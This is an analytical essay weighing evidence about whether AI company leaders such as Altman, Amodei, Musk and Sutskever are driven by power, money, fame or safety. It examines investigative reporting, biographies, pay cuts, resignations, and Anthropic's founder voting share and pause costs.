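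Altman's own replies support the milder reading. He told Farrow that a people-pleasing tendency and a dislike of conflict had caused him problems, particularly early in his career, and that he was moving past them. In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger thezvi, who thinks Altman plainly can't be trusted, called Farrow's article mostly fair but written to make things look suspicious. He also quotes people on a call after the firing who remembered Altman telling the board, "I can't change my personality." Altman said he didn't recall this or several other episodes, which neither confirms nor denies them.

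Altman called the article "incendiary" after it was published. The Decoder reports that he later took the word back, saying it was a bad choice on a tough day.

The 2017 emails show that Altman wanted to be chief executive. The investigation adds that he got the title after privately agreeing with Brockman and Sutskever that he would resign if they both asked him to. All three men confirm the pact. Farrow and Marantz describe it as an exchange for the title, but Altman says he took the job only because others asked him to, and Brockman calls the offer "purely altruistic". Someone who cared only about control would be unlikely to volunteer to give two colleagues the power to remove him. But the offer may have helped him get the job, and the board did not know about it.

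### Paul Graham on Altman and power

Paul Graham, who founded Y Combinator and chose Altman to run it, disputes what Farrow and Marantz reported about him. They wrote that Graham had privately been clear that Altman lost the Y Combinator job because its partners mistrusted him, and that Graham told colleagues "Sam had been lying to us all the time." They based their account on several founders and partners and on records from the period.

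Graham replied publicly that this account of his actions was false. He wrote that he and his wife, Jessica Livingston, had asked Altman to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI, and would have been happy for him to stay. As he remembers the conversation about lying, a partner told him that some partners were unhappy, and he answered that Altman had said they were all happy, "so he was either out of touch or lying to us". Graham added that Altman's successor had made the same mistake.

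If Graham remembers correctly, the original remark included two possibilities, and his colleagues passed on only one. He has some reason to soften the story, since he picked Altman for the job. According to thezvi, Graham's statement doesn't really contradict the article. Gruber points out that Graham still has not said Altman is honest. The episode shows only one thing about motive, which is that Altman chose OpenAI when he was made to choose.

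Graham has been more direct about power. In 2016 he told The New Yorker that Altman was extremely good at becoming powerful, which describes a talent but not necessarily a desire. In March 2023 The New York Times asked him why Altman was working on something that would not make him richer. Graham said one answer is that many people do this once they have enough money, "which Sam probably does", and the other is that "he likes power" (reprinted in Fortune, 2023).

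This is good evidence by most of the four tests. Graham is named, has known Altman since Altman was a student, and is a friend with no obvious reason to make him sound worse. But Graham gave a reporter two possible explanations, and people who repeat only the second make Graham sound more certain than he was. Even if Altman likes power, that doesn't show he would accept a risk of extinction to get it.

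### Danger, money and the "countries plan"

Only a few passages in the investigation connect a reward with a danger, and the most striking describes what OpenAI employees called the "countries plan". In the company's early years, executives discussed making nations compete to fund it. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said that Brockman wanted to set up a prisoner's dilemma in which each country would feel it had to pay in case the others did, making it "kind of dangerous" not to pay. The idea of offering the technology to Vladimir Putin appalled Page Hedley, who advised the company on policy.

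The executives raised the plan with at least one potential donor and dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. Hedley felt that Altman always gave more weight to the prospect of losing staff than to the thought that the plan "might cause a war between great powers".

Hedley, a colleague who was present, says that Brockman gave too little weight to an enormous danger. This is Hedley's impression of Brockman's reasoning, and the reward at stake was money for the company. Brockman says he was not serious, and OpenAI describes the plan as one of many ideas it considered. Clark later co-founded Anthropic, so he has a competitor's interest in the story. Farrow and Marantz also cite documents from the time, which suggest that the discussion went further than a joke.

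In the summer of 2017, according to a passage of the investigation that thezvi quotes, Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions in public money to compete with it. Asked for evidence, he said, "I've heard things." He promised to send one official more information but never did. Altman does not recall describing China's efforts in exactly that way. If the report is accurate, he was using the "someone else will build it" argument to raise money before he could show that anyone else was building it. By contrast, the physicists at Los Alamos feared a German programme for reasons that had seemed good when they joined.

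Money also seems to have competed with safety in 2023. OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to keep superintelligence under control, and warned that failure could lead to human extinction. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured so far. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told Farrow and Marantz that the team got between 1 and 2 percent of the company's computing power. The two percentages may be shares of different totals, because OpenAI kept buying chips, but the total would have had to grow tenfold for 2 percent of it to match the original promise.

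Researchers on the team believed that OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, called the announcement "a pretty effective retention tool". An OpenAI employee who writes as roon said in reply to the article that alignment remains one of the company's largest research programmes and one of those with the most computing power. Even on the critics' account, commercial pressure is enough to explain the shortfall, and nobody involved mentions fame or the joy of discovery.

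Altman may worry less than he used to. He told the reporters, "My vibes don't match a lot of the traditional A.I.-safety stuff". If he now thinks the danger is slight, he needs no unusual reward to carry on. Marantz contrasts the remark with Altman's early pitch, when he told recruits that he was as frightened as they were, and concludes that "either you were lying then or you're lying now". Remnick raised a third possibility, that Altman changed his mind. Marantz answered that Altman doesn't claim that new research reassured him and has instead redefined the problem, so that alignment now resembles the nuisance of apps that waste our time. Farrow thinks Altman believed what he said both times.

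### Oppenheimer and the prize

Remnick asked Marantz why the article compares Altman to Oppenheimer. Marantz answered that Altman constantly "compares himself to Oppenheimer", and gave as an example Altman's May 2015 email proposing a Manhattan Project for AI. But in that email Altman was comparing one organisation to another, and someone who proposes setting up such a project is closer to General Groves than to Oppenheimer.

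Other remarks fit Marantz's description better. Altman pointed out to The New York Times in 2023 that he and Oppenheimer share a birthday. In a 2025 podcast quoted by Platformer, Altman spoke of moments when scientists look at their creation and ask, "what have we done?", and added, "Maybe it's great, maybe it's bad". He evidently thinks his work is among the most momentous in the history of science, and he has said as much elsewhere. It is less clear whether he wants people to remember him for it. Oppenheimer is an odd model for someone who only wants glory, since people remember him as much for his regrets and public humiliation as for the bomb.

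People in the industry talk about who will win an "AGI dictatorship" or get the ring of power. Marantz thinks that the rivals Altman, Amodei and Musk each believe "anything is worth doing to win that competition". If this were literally true, each man's risk limit would be 100 percent.

Marantz marks this as an interpretation by saying "I think". He had just described how Altman publicly supported Anthropic's limits on military use of its AI while privately negotiating for the same Pentagon contract. That is evidence of underhanded competition, but a person can be ruthless towards competitors without being willing to risk everyone's life. Altman's conduct also shows limits, since he gave up the countries plan rather than lose employees. A man who would do anything to win might have done the same, but only if he thought the employees were worth more to him than the money.

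### The biographies

Altman's two main biographers had different access to him. Keach Hagey, a reporter at The Wall Street Journal, interviewed him for *The Optimist* (2025). She portrays him as a gifted dealmaker who loves risk and believes in technological progress with almost religious conviction. Karen Hao wrote *Empire of AI* (2025) without his cooperation, although she had spent time inside OpenAI as a reporter years earlier. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, she spoke to leaders, scientists and entry-level workers. Hao concludes that OpenAI's mission may have begun as sincere idealism but became a way to gather people, money and power. Before the two books came out, Altman said publicly that he had taken part in Hagey's and another by Ashlee Vance, and complained that some people were intent on twisting things.

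Neither reporter's method is clearly better. Altman could charm Hagey, or at least put his own case to her at length, while Hao depended more on people with complaints. Hagey's conclusion bears more directly on risk, because someone who loves risk may accept more danger in pursuit of any reward, even a cure for cancer. But her evidence comes mostly from business, where a failed bet costs investors their money.

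Writers who suspect Altman of wanting control also mention that he has praised a book about Napoleon. The praise is documented, but it is very weak evidence. Many people enjoy reading about Napoleon without wanting his power, and a chief executive might admire his grasp of organisation or psychology. It would be stronger evidence if Altman had said what he would do with that power.

In a passage that Slashdot reproduces, Hao describes Sutskever explaining a plan to new researchers at OpenAI. He began, "Once we all get into the bunker", and a researcher interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. Sutskever replied that they would definitely build one before they released AGI, though going into it would be optional. He said governments everywhere would want the technology and its makers would need protection.

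The exact words come from one unnamed researcher who was there. Two other people confirmed to Hao that Sutskever often talked about a bunker. The researcher also told Hao that Sutskever belonged to a group who believe that AGI "will bring about a rapture". This is one colleague's description of other people's beliefs, and "rapture" could mean anything from religious awe to a strong expectation of change.

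If Sutskever meant the bunker seriously, he expected the release of AGI to put his colleagues in physical danger and still planned to release it. But he was worried that governments would seize the technology, which is closer to what wartime physicists feared than to a fear of extinction. A bunker would not protect anyone from a superintelligence that was trying to kill everyone. Nothing in the story indicates what he hoped to gain.

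Walter Isaacson followed Musk for about two years for *Elon Musk* (2023), sitting in on meetings and watching him lose his temper, so he saw more firsthand than most biographers do. Musk told him about a few great missions, including settling Mars and protecting humanity from dangerous AI. Isaacson concluded that Musk sincerely believes in them and also craves drama. Roelof Botha, who worked with Musk at PayPal, told Isaacson that most entrepreneurs try to reduce risk while Musk tries to increase it. Botha was speaking from experience, but that experience was of Musk gambling with companies and fortunes, including his own.

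Isaacson had close access to Musk but still misunderstood what Musk told him about limiting Ukraine's use of his satellites near Crimea in 2022. He had to correct his account soon after his biography of Musk was published. Biographers mostly have to rely on what their subjects say about their motives, since they can't observe motives the way they can observe a meeting.

Sebastian Mallaby spent many hours interviewing Hassabis for *The Infinity Machine* (2026) and presents him as a man who wants AI above all as a tool for understanding the universe. This is a scientific form of the creation motive, in which the machine is a means to further discoveries. Hassabis has told audiences the same thing for years, which may mean that it is true or only that he is consistent. Mallaby heard it from Hassabis directly, but nobody else can check what Hassabis feels. A better test would be testimony from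 former colleagues about how he behaved when caution would have meant giving up a discovery.

### Musk's story about Larry Page

Musk has testified that he argued about AI with Google co-founder Larry Page, and that when he spoke up for humanity's survival, Page called him a "specieist", someone who unfairly favours his own species. If Page meant it, he held something like the successor view while leading the company that had bought DeepMind.

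Musk has a lot to gain from the story. It explains why he helped found OpenAI, and it casts him as humanity's defender in a lawsuit that depended on his good intentions. He and Page were close friends until they fell out over AI, and Musk now competes with Google.

Another witness, however, supports Musk's account. In his book *Life 3.0* (2017), published years before the lawsuit, the AI safety campaigner Max Tegmark described Musk and Page arguing at a party, and he too reported that Page called Musk "specieist". Musk gave millions of dollars to the institute that Tegmark co-founded, so Tegmark is not a neutral observer, but he presents Page's view with some sympathy. The accounts differ on the date. Isaacson places the argument at Musk's birthday party in 2013, while The New York Times has placed it at his birthday party in 2015. Musk and Page may have argued about this more than once,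 or somebody may have misremembered the year. Page does not appear to have given his own version in public.

So Page probably did use the word, but what he meant by it is less certain. In Tegmark's account, Page argued that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome will almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. He feared that alarm about AI would delay this future or put the technology in military hands. Page was therefore predicting a good outcome and may have imagined humans living happily beside the machines. Musk's shorter version makes it sound as if Page had considered human extinction and did not mind. A teasing word at a party isn't enough evidence to tell which of these he believed, or what risk he would have taken.

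### Tristan Harris's two claims

In a 2025 podcast interview, Tristan Harris, who runs a campaign for safer technology, passed on a friend's summary of private conversations with many people at the top of AI companies. When the friend pressed them on why they were building AI, they fell back on saying that it was inevitable, that digital life would replace biological life, and that this would be a good thing anyway. The friend thought that underneath, they longed to meet the most intelligent being they had ever encountered. In the friend's account, they found it thrilling to start a fire, and since they expected to die either way, they would rather light it and "see what happens".

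Harris's public account comes from an unnamed friend, who summarised conversations with unnamed executives. It would be much stronger evidence if one named founder had said it. No executive can dispute it, because nobody knows whom it describes. The friend also combined several people's answers. One executive may have said that AI was inevitable, a second may have welcomed digital successors and a third may have wanted to meet a superior mind, and perhaps none of them would accept all three views. The part about lighting the fire reads like the friend's own image of their attitude, but critics now repeat it as though the executives had said it.

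Parts of the summary match on-the-record statements. Sutton thinks succession is inevitable and can be welcome, and Musk wants to be alive to see superintelligence arrive. The idea that builders "die either way" resembles Bostrom's argument that mortal people may rationally accept risky surgery. These parallels make it more plausible that the friend heard such things from somebody, but they do not show how many executives think this way, and the friend could have picked up the ideas from public debate.

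The second claim is Harris's own theory that a builder may find even the end of the world tolerable if the system that ends it carries "your logo". He does not report that any builder told him this, so he is assuming the motive. It is a form of the wish for a legacy that outlasts humanity, and it would make sense only if the machines remembered who made them or the builder valued authorship even with nobody left to admire it.

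The theory also depends on what the builder thinks would happen otherwise. If Mara is convinced that staying out means a rival will kill everyone, she would see no added danger in her own system, and even a slight preference for seeing her logo on it would be enough to make her build. That would be grim vanity, but it would not show that she would risk a safe world to satisfy it. To support the stronger claim, Harris would need a builder who believed humanity would survive without them and still wanted to go ahead.

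## Choices in which AI builders gave up money or kept control

A builder's choice to give up money is better evidence of motive than what the builder or anyone else says, because talking requires little sacrifice. Like the pay cuts that economists study, such a choice shows that the builder wanted something else more than the money, but it doesn't show what.

Suppose Mara takes a lower salary at a laboratory that gives her a vote on its AI system's values. She may want power, but she may also want the vote because she thinks her colleagues are careless, or she may expect the job to make her richer in ten years. A choice favours one explanation over another only if the two explanations predict different choices. To tell whether Mara wants power or money, we would have to see her choose between a job with more power and one that would make her richer, even in the long run. To tell whether she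 wants power or safety, we would have to see whether she gave up the vote when somebody more careful than she is could take it.

### Pay cuts at OpenAI

Google reportedly offered Ilya Sutskever $6 million a year when OpenAI was recruiting him in 2015. OpenAI's tax filing shows that it paid him more than $1.9 million in 2016, including a signing bonus, so he gave up roughly $4 million a year. OpenAI was then a nonprofit with no shares of its own to give him, and someone who cared most about money would probably have stayed at Google. Sutskever said in a 2025 deposition that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI. That interest is probably worth many times the salary he gave up, but he could hardly have counted on it in 2015.

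The choice is weaker evidence about his other motives. Google had far more computing power, so a love of discovery might have kept him there, unless he thought a small laboratory devoted to AGI would reach it sooner. OpenAI also made him its research director and promised to work for everyone's benefit, so he could have accepted for status, for influence or to do good.

Wojciech Zaremba, who gave up roughly $700,000 a year, told Wired in 2016 that the huge offers from other companies had put him off. He suspected the companies wanted to stop OpenAI from getting started as much as they wanted to hire him. This suggests he cared about the project itself, though he was speaking as one of its founders.

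Staying at OpenAI later became a much smaller sacrifice. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered his researchers signing bonuses of $100 million and that none of his best people had yet accepted. By then those researchers had a stake in one of the world's most valuable startups, so even someone who cared only about money could have turned Meta down.

### Altman's missing shares

Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, that it paid him enough for health insurance, and that he did the job because he loved it, though he had a small indirect interest through a Y Combinator fund. If his main aim had been to get as rich as possible, he would have asked for shares when OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019.

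But he was already wealthy. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal estimated that his other investments were worth at least $2.8 billion. They included a stake in Reddit, which agreed that year to let OpenAI use its posts, so he could gain from OpenAI's business without owning any of it. He also said on the *All-In* podcast that he took no shares because most of the nonprofit's directors had to have no financial interest in the company, and that he felt he had enough money. By that account, going without shares made it easier for him to sit on the board.

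In 2024 several news outlets reported that OpenAI was considering giving Sam Altman about 7 percent of the company. The restructuring of October 2025, which turned the business into a public benefit corporation, gave him no shares. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the nonprofit foundation kept 26 percent of the shares and can appoint or remove every director. Now that the business has ordinary shares, its board could grant Altman some.

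Altman therefore gave up a fortune but little control. He had no shares to vote when the board fired him in 2023, yet pressure from employees and investors brought him back, and most of the directors who had fired him left. His choice is consistent with preferring power to money, but also with having enough money and enjoying his work.

### Anthropic's two special shares

Anthropic's filing of October 26, 2026, made before its initial public offering, contains the clearest separation of money from control. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds a single "Class F" share. That share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, but no claim on profits. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic equity, and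 could give away as much as 98 percent and still have a say in how the Class F share votes.

Each of Anthropic's seven founders holds about 240 million ordinary shares. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives a closing price of $88.91 near the end of the first week of trading, which made each holding worth about $21.3 billion. Amodei's pay for 2025 was nearly $18 million, less than a thousandth of the value of his holding. If the founders keep their pledges, each will give away about $17 billion at the same price and keep about $4.3 billion. The seven would then own roughly 2 percent of the company and still have a majority of the vote, while Amazon, which owns 14.6 percent, has no vote on general matters.

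The founders have pledged to give away most of their money but are keeping their votes, as one would expect from people who care more about control. The pledge is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because someone with $4.3 billion can buy nearly everything that someone with $21.3 billion can, and the founders have not yet given the money. Donors usually choose the causes, so a very large gift also lets them shape the future. It can make their names last too, as it did for Alfred Nobel, who is remembered more for his prizes than for his explosives.

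Keeping the votes may not have cost them anything either. Wasserman found lower valuations at startups whose founders kept control, but Lichtenberg cites more favorable figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter for companies going public. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with more than one class of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4. This may be because good companies can demand better terms. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class, so it is common for founders to keep extra votes, and most who do are not trying to govern AGI.

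### Protection from shareholders

Anthropic says its founders need to be able to put the mission before profit. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters report in Ya Libnan, quotes the company's filing, which describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". In the filing, Anthropic warns investors that the arrangement may lead to decisions that hurt the share price. It also says it has chosen not to develop image and video generators, despite their commercial appeal, so that it can use its computing power for research and safety.

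Besides the founders' majority, Anthropic already had another protection, a Long-Term Benefit Trust designed for five trustees with no financial stake. The trust elects four of the company's seven directors, and the general vote, where the founders have their majority, elects the other three. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous LessWrong contributor loops (2026) describes the board shortly before the listing, when common shareholders elected two directors, investors with preferred shares elected one, and the trust elected four. The investors therefore lost their seat, while the trust kept its majority.

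A person who wanted to rule alone would not have set up such a trust, and the founders did so years before the listing. Setting it up is better evidence of restraint than their decision to leave it in place in 2026, because removing the trust's special share would have required the trust's consent, according to the interpretation of the company's charter in loops.

Critics doubt that the trust limits the founders much. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and can overrule the trust if the employees support them. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its members include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that trustees have no authority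 over daily management or strategy, so they act mainly through the directors they choose. The founders helped choose the first trustees. Trustees now appoint their own successors but must give notice to a board committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is putting Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on that committee.

Any four of the seven founders can decide how their special share votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no four agree, its votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. The founders may also name successors, but the names and their order of priority are confidential (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a founder has chosen a safety researcher or a relative. The special share disappears if the number of remaining founders and successors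 stays below three for 90 days.

The founders could have given the 50.1 percent to the trust if they had only wanted to keep shareholders from overriding the mission. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before, so this voting majority was new. By holding it themselves, they showed that they wanted the mission protected by their own judgement in particular. A control motive would explain this, but so would a sincere belief that they understand the danger better than a central banker does. The arrangement is good evidence that they value control more than their last $17 billion, but it doesn't show what they want the control for.

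### Musk's robots and Zuckerberg's votes

Musk has been unusually open about wanting voting power at Tesla. On an investor call in October 2025, he asked what would happen if he built an "enormous robot army" and shareholders then removed him. He said he would not be comfortable building it without "a strong influence", which he distinguished from control. The next month, shareholders approved a share award that could be worth about $1 trillion and raise his stake to roughly 25 percent if Tesla meets very ambitious targets.

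The award would bring Musk both money and votes, so accepting it doesn't reveal which he wanted. But he had written earlier, in January 2024, that he would have been happy with a second class of shares that gave him the votes, and that he had been told Tesla could not create one after going public. If he meant it, he wanted influence more than wealth.

Musk also wrote that without about 25 percent of the vote, he would rather build such products outside Tesla. Moving the robots to a company he controlled would make sense if he thought they were too dangerous for one he didn't, but someone who mainly wanted power would make the same threat. He was not proposing to leave the robots unbuilt. SpaceX has since gone public in a listing that concentrated power in Musk alone, whereas Anthropic divided power among seven people.

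Mark Zuckerberg has long controlled Meta through shares that carry ten votes each, which give him around 60 percent of the votes although he owns around 13 percent of the company. In 2015 he and his wife pledged to give away 99 percent of their shares during their lives. The next year the company, then called Facebook, proposed a new class of non-voting stock that would have let him do so without losing control. It dropped the plan in 2017, shortly before a shareholder lawsuit was due to go to trial. He said the shares had risen so much that he could pay for his philanthropy and keep control without the new stock.

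Like Anthropic's founders, Zuckerberg was willing to give up most of his fortune but not his voting control. He had arranged that control years before his company was trying to build superintelligence, so he evidently did not acquire it to decide the future of AI. Founders can want control of a social network simply because they made it, and founders of AI companies may want control partly for the same reason.

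Meta's case also counts against Anthropic's argument that a company is safer when shareholders cannot interfere, because shareholders sometimes want more caution than the founder does. Ya Libnan reported that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholder activists who had raised the subject at its annual meetings.

### People who left

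Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in 2023, at 75, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how his words affected the company. He also said he was getting too old for technical work, and he had been wealthy since selling his small company to Google a decade earlier. Ordinary retirement would explain his departure, but not why he spent the following years warning people about a technology that had made him famous. He gave up little money or power by leaving, but he put part of his reputation at risk.

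Jacob Coxon, who was 27 when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had more to lose. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that he left two months before he would have gained the right to his stock options. The resignation made him famous. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a personal blog post, counts 169 million views of his statement, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's statement on leaving OpenAI. But Coxon could not have expected that, and anyone who wanted both attention and money would have waited until November. The timing is therefore fairly strong evidence that he was sincere. He also gave up the work, so any pleasure he took in discovery was not enough to keep him there.

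The case of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, separates conscience from money even more clearly. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he believed he would lose shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. He could have kept the shares by agreeing to stay silent. OpenAI later said it would not take them away.

These men's choices show that fear of catastrophe can outweigh money for people who do this work, but not how a founder would choose, because none of them had control of a company to give up. Amodei said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and then published a plan that involved continuing to build. His decision to stay when Coxon resigned doesn't necessarily mean that he had different motives, because their positions differed. One researcher can do little to change a company's course from inside, so resigning may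 have been Coxon's most effective protest. Amodei could reasonably think that he would reduce the danger more by staying in charge, which would also let him keep his company.

### What it costs to slow down

Amodei set out his plan in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he called for the whole industry to slow down. Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the call. They could do so and still want to be first, because a slowdown that binds everyone need not keep any of them from first place.

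If ten more years of work would cut the risk of extinction from 20 to 5 percent, Mara does better to wait even if she wants fame, as long as she is sure of being first. If she doesn't want fame, she should still wait, since waiting is worth 95 to her and building now only 80. Her support for a collective delay would therefore not be evidence of how much she wants to be remembered.

A rule that slows every company equally may even help the one in the lead. If a company is ahead by three months of work at full speed and a rule halves everyone's speed, its rivals need six months to reach where it is now. A limit on how capable anyone's models may be has the opposite effect, because the leading company has to stop while the others catch up. The head of a leading company who supported such a limit would be giving up something an ambitious person wants. Musk's support is harder to interpret, since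 the heads of companies that are behind may back a slowdown to gain time.

Slowing down together would still have drawbacks for AI builders. Revenue might arrive later, older founders might not live to see the result, and a government strong enough to enforce the rules would take some decisions away from the companies. Someone who wanted complete control would dislike losing those decisions, so calling for a joint slowdown is evidence against the most extreme version of the control motive. The evidence is weak because nobody has to give anything up until governments act.

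Whether a company would pause alone is a better test. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators even if its rivals do not, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also takes it to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve self-improving AI, which Coxon accused both his employers of racing towards.

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that boards should work out what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch. The published figures allow a rough estimate for Anthropic. The company owes about $70.7 billion under its contracts in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, presumably nearly all of it for computing, or roughly $17 billion per 90 days. Its revenue for the whole third quarter was about the same, at $16.8 billion according to Mowshowitz.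 But existing models would keep earning money during a pause in new ones. The share sale also raised about $117 billion after costs, enough to meet those contracts for more than a year and a half with no revenue.

Anthropic could therefore afford to pause for a few months, but it might lose its competitive position. Mowshowitz considers its 45 percent revenue growth in the third quarter disappointing and links the slowdown to a period when its models were less useful than its competitors'. Customers can switch quickly, and after a long pause researchers might leave too. A founder who wanted money, fame or control would have reason to refuse to pause, but so would one who wanted only safety and thought the company's rivals were more reckless.

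Through Anthropic's own policy, the founders have made it harder for themselves to act on that last argument, that "someone else will build it". Sharma explains that the chief executive and another officer normally make the final decision on whether a plan to develop or release a model is safe enough. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to the risk that other companies already pose, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve it. If the board or trust refused, and the founders accepted a serious loss to a rival, that would be real evidence that they put safety before winning.

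### Control without a fortune, and safety without control

Anthropic's founders arranged to give up most of the money from their shares but keep the votes, which is the best evidence that some AI builders prefer control to money. Zuckerberg's abandoned 2016 plan would also have separated money from votes, and Musk said he would have accepted such an arrangement. Sutskever's pay cut shows only that he valued something else above a larger salary.

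None of these choices shows whether a builder wanted control for its own sake or out of concern for safety, because a builder who trusts their own judgement more than anyone else's will want the deciding vote either way. The choice not to give the trustees Anthropic's majority comes closest to showing a wish for control, but concern for safety could also explain it if the founders really are better judges of the danger.

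In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if another careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Keeping that promise would suggest that OpenAI's leaders care more about a safe outcome than about being in charge, since a leader who wanted control would find reasons why no rival was careful enough. So far, OpenAI has not stopped competing with anyone. That fits both motives, because its leaders judge whether a rival has met the conditions, and they may honestly believe that none has.
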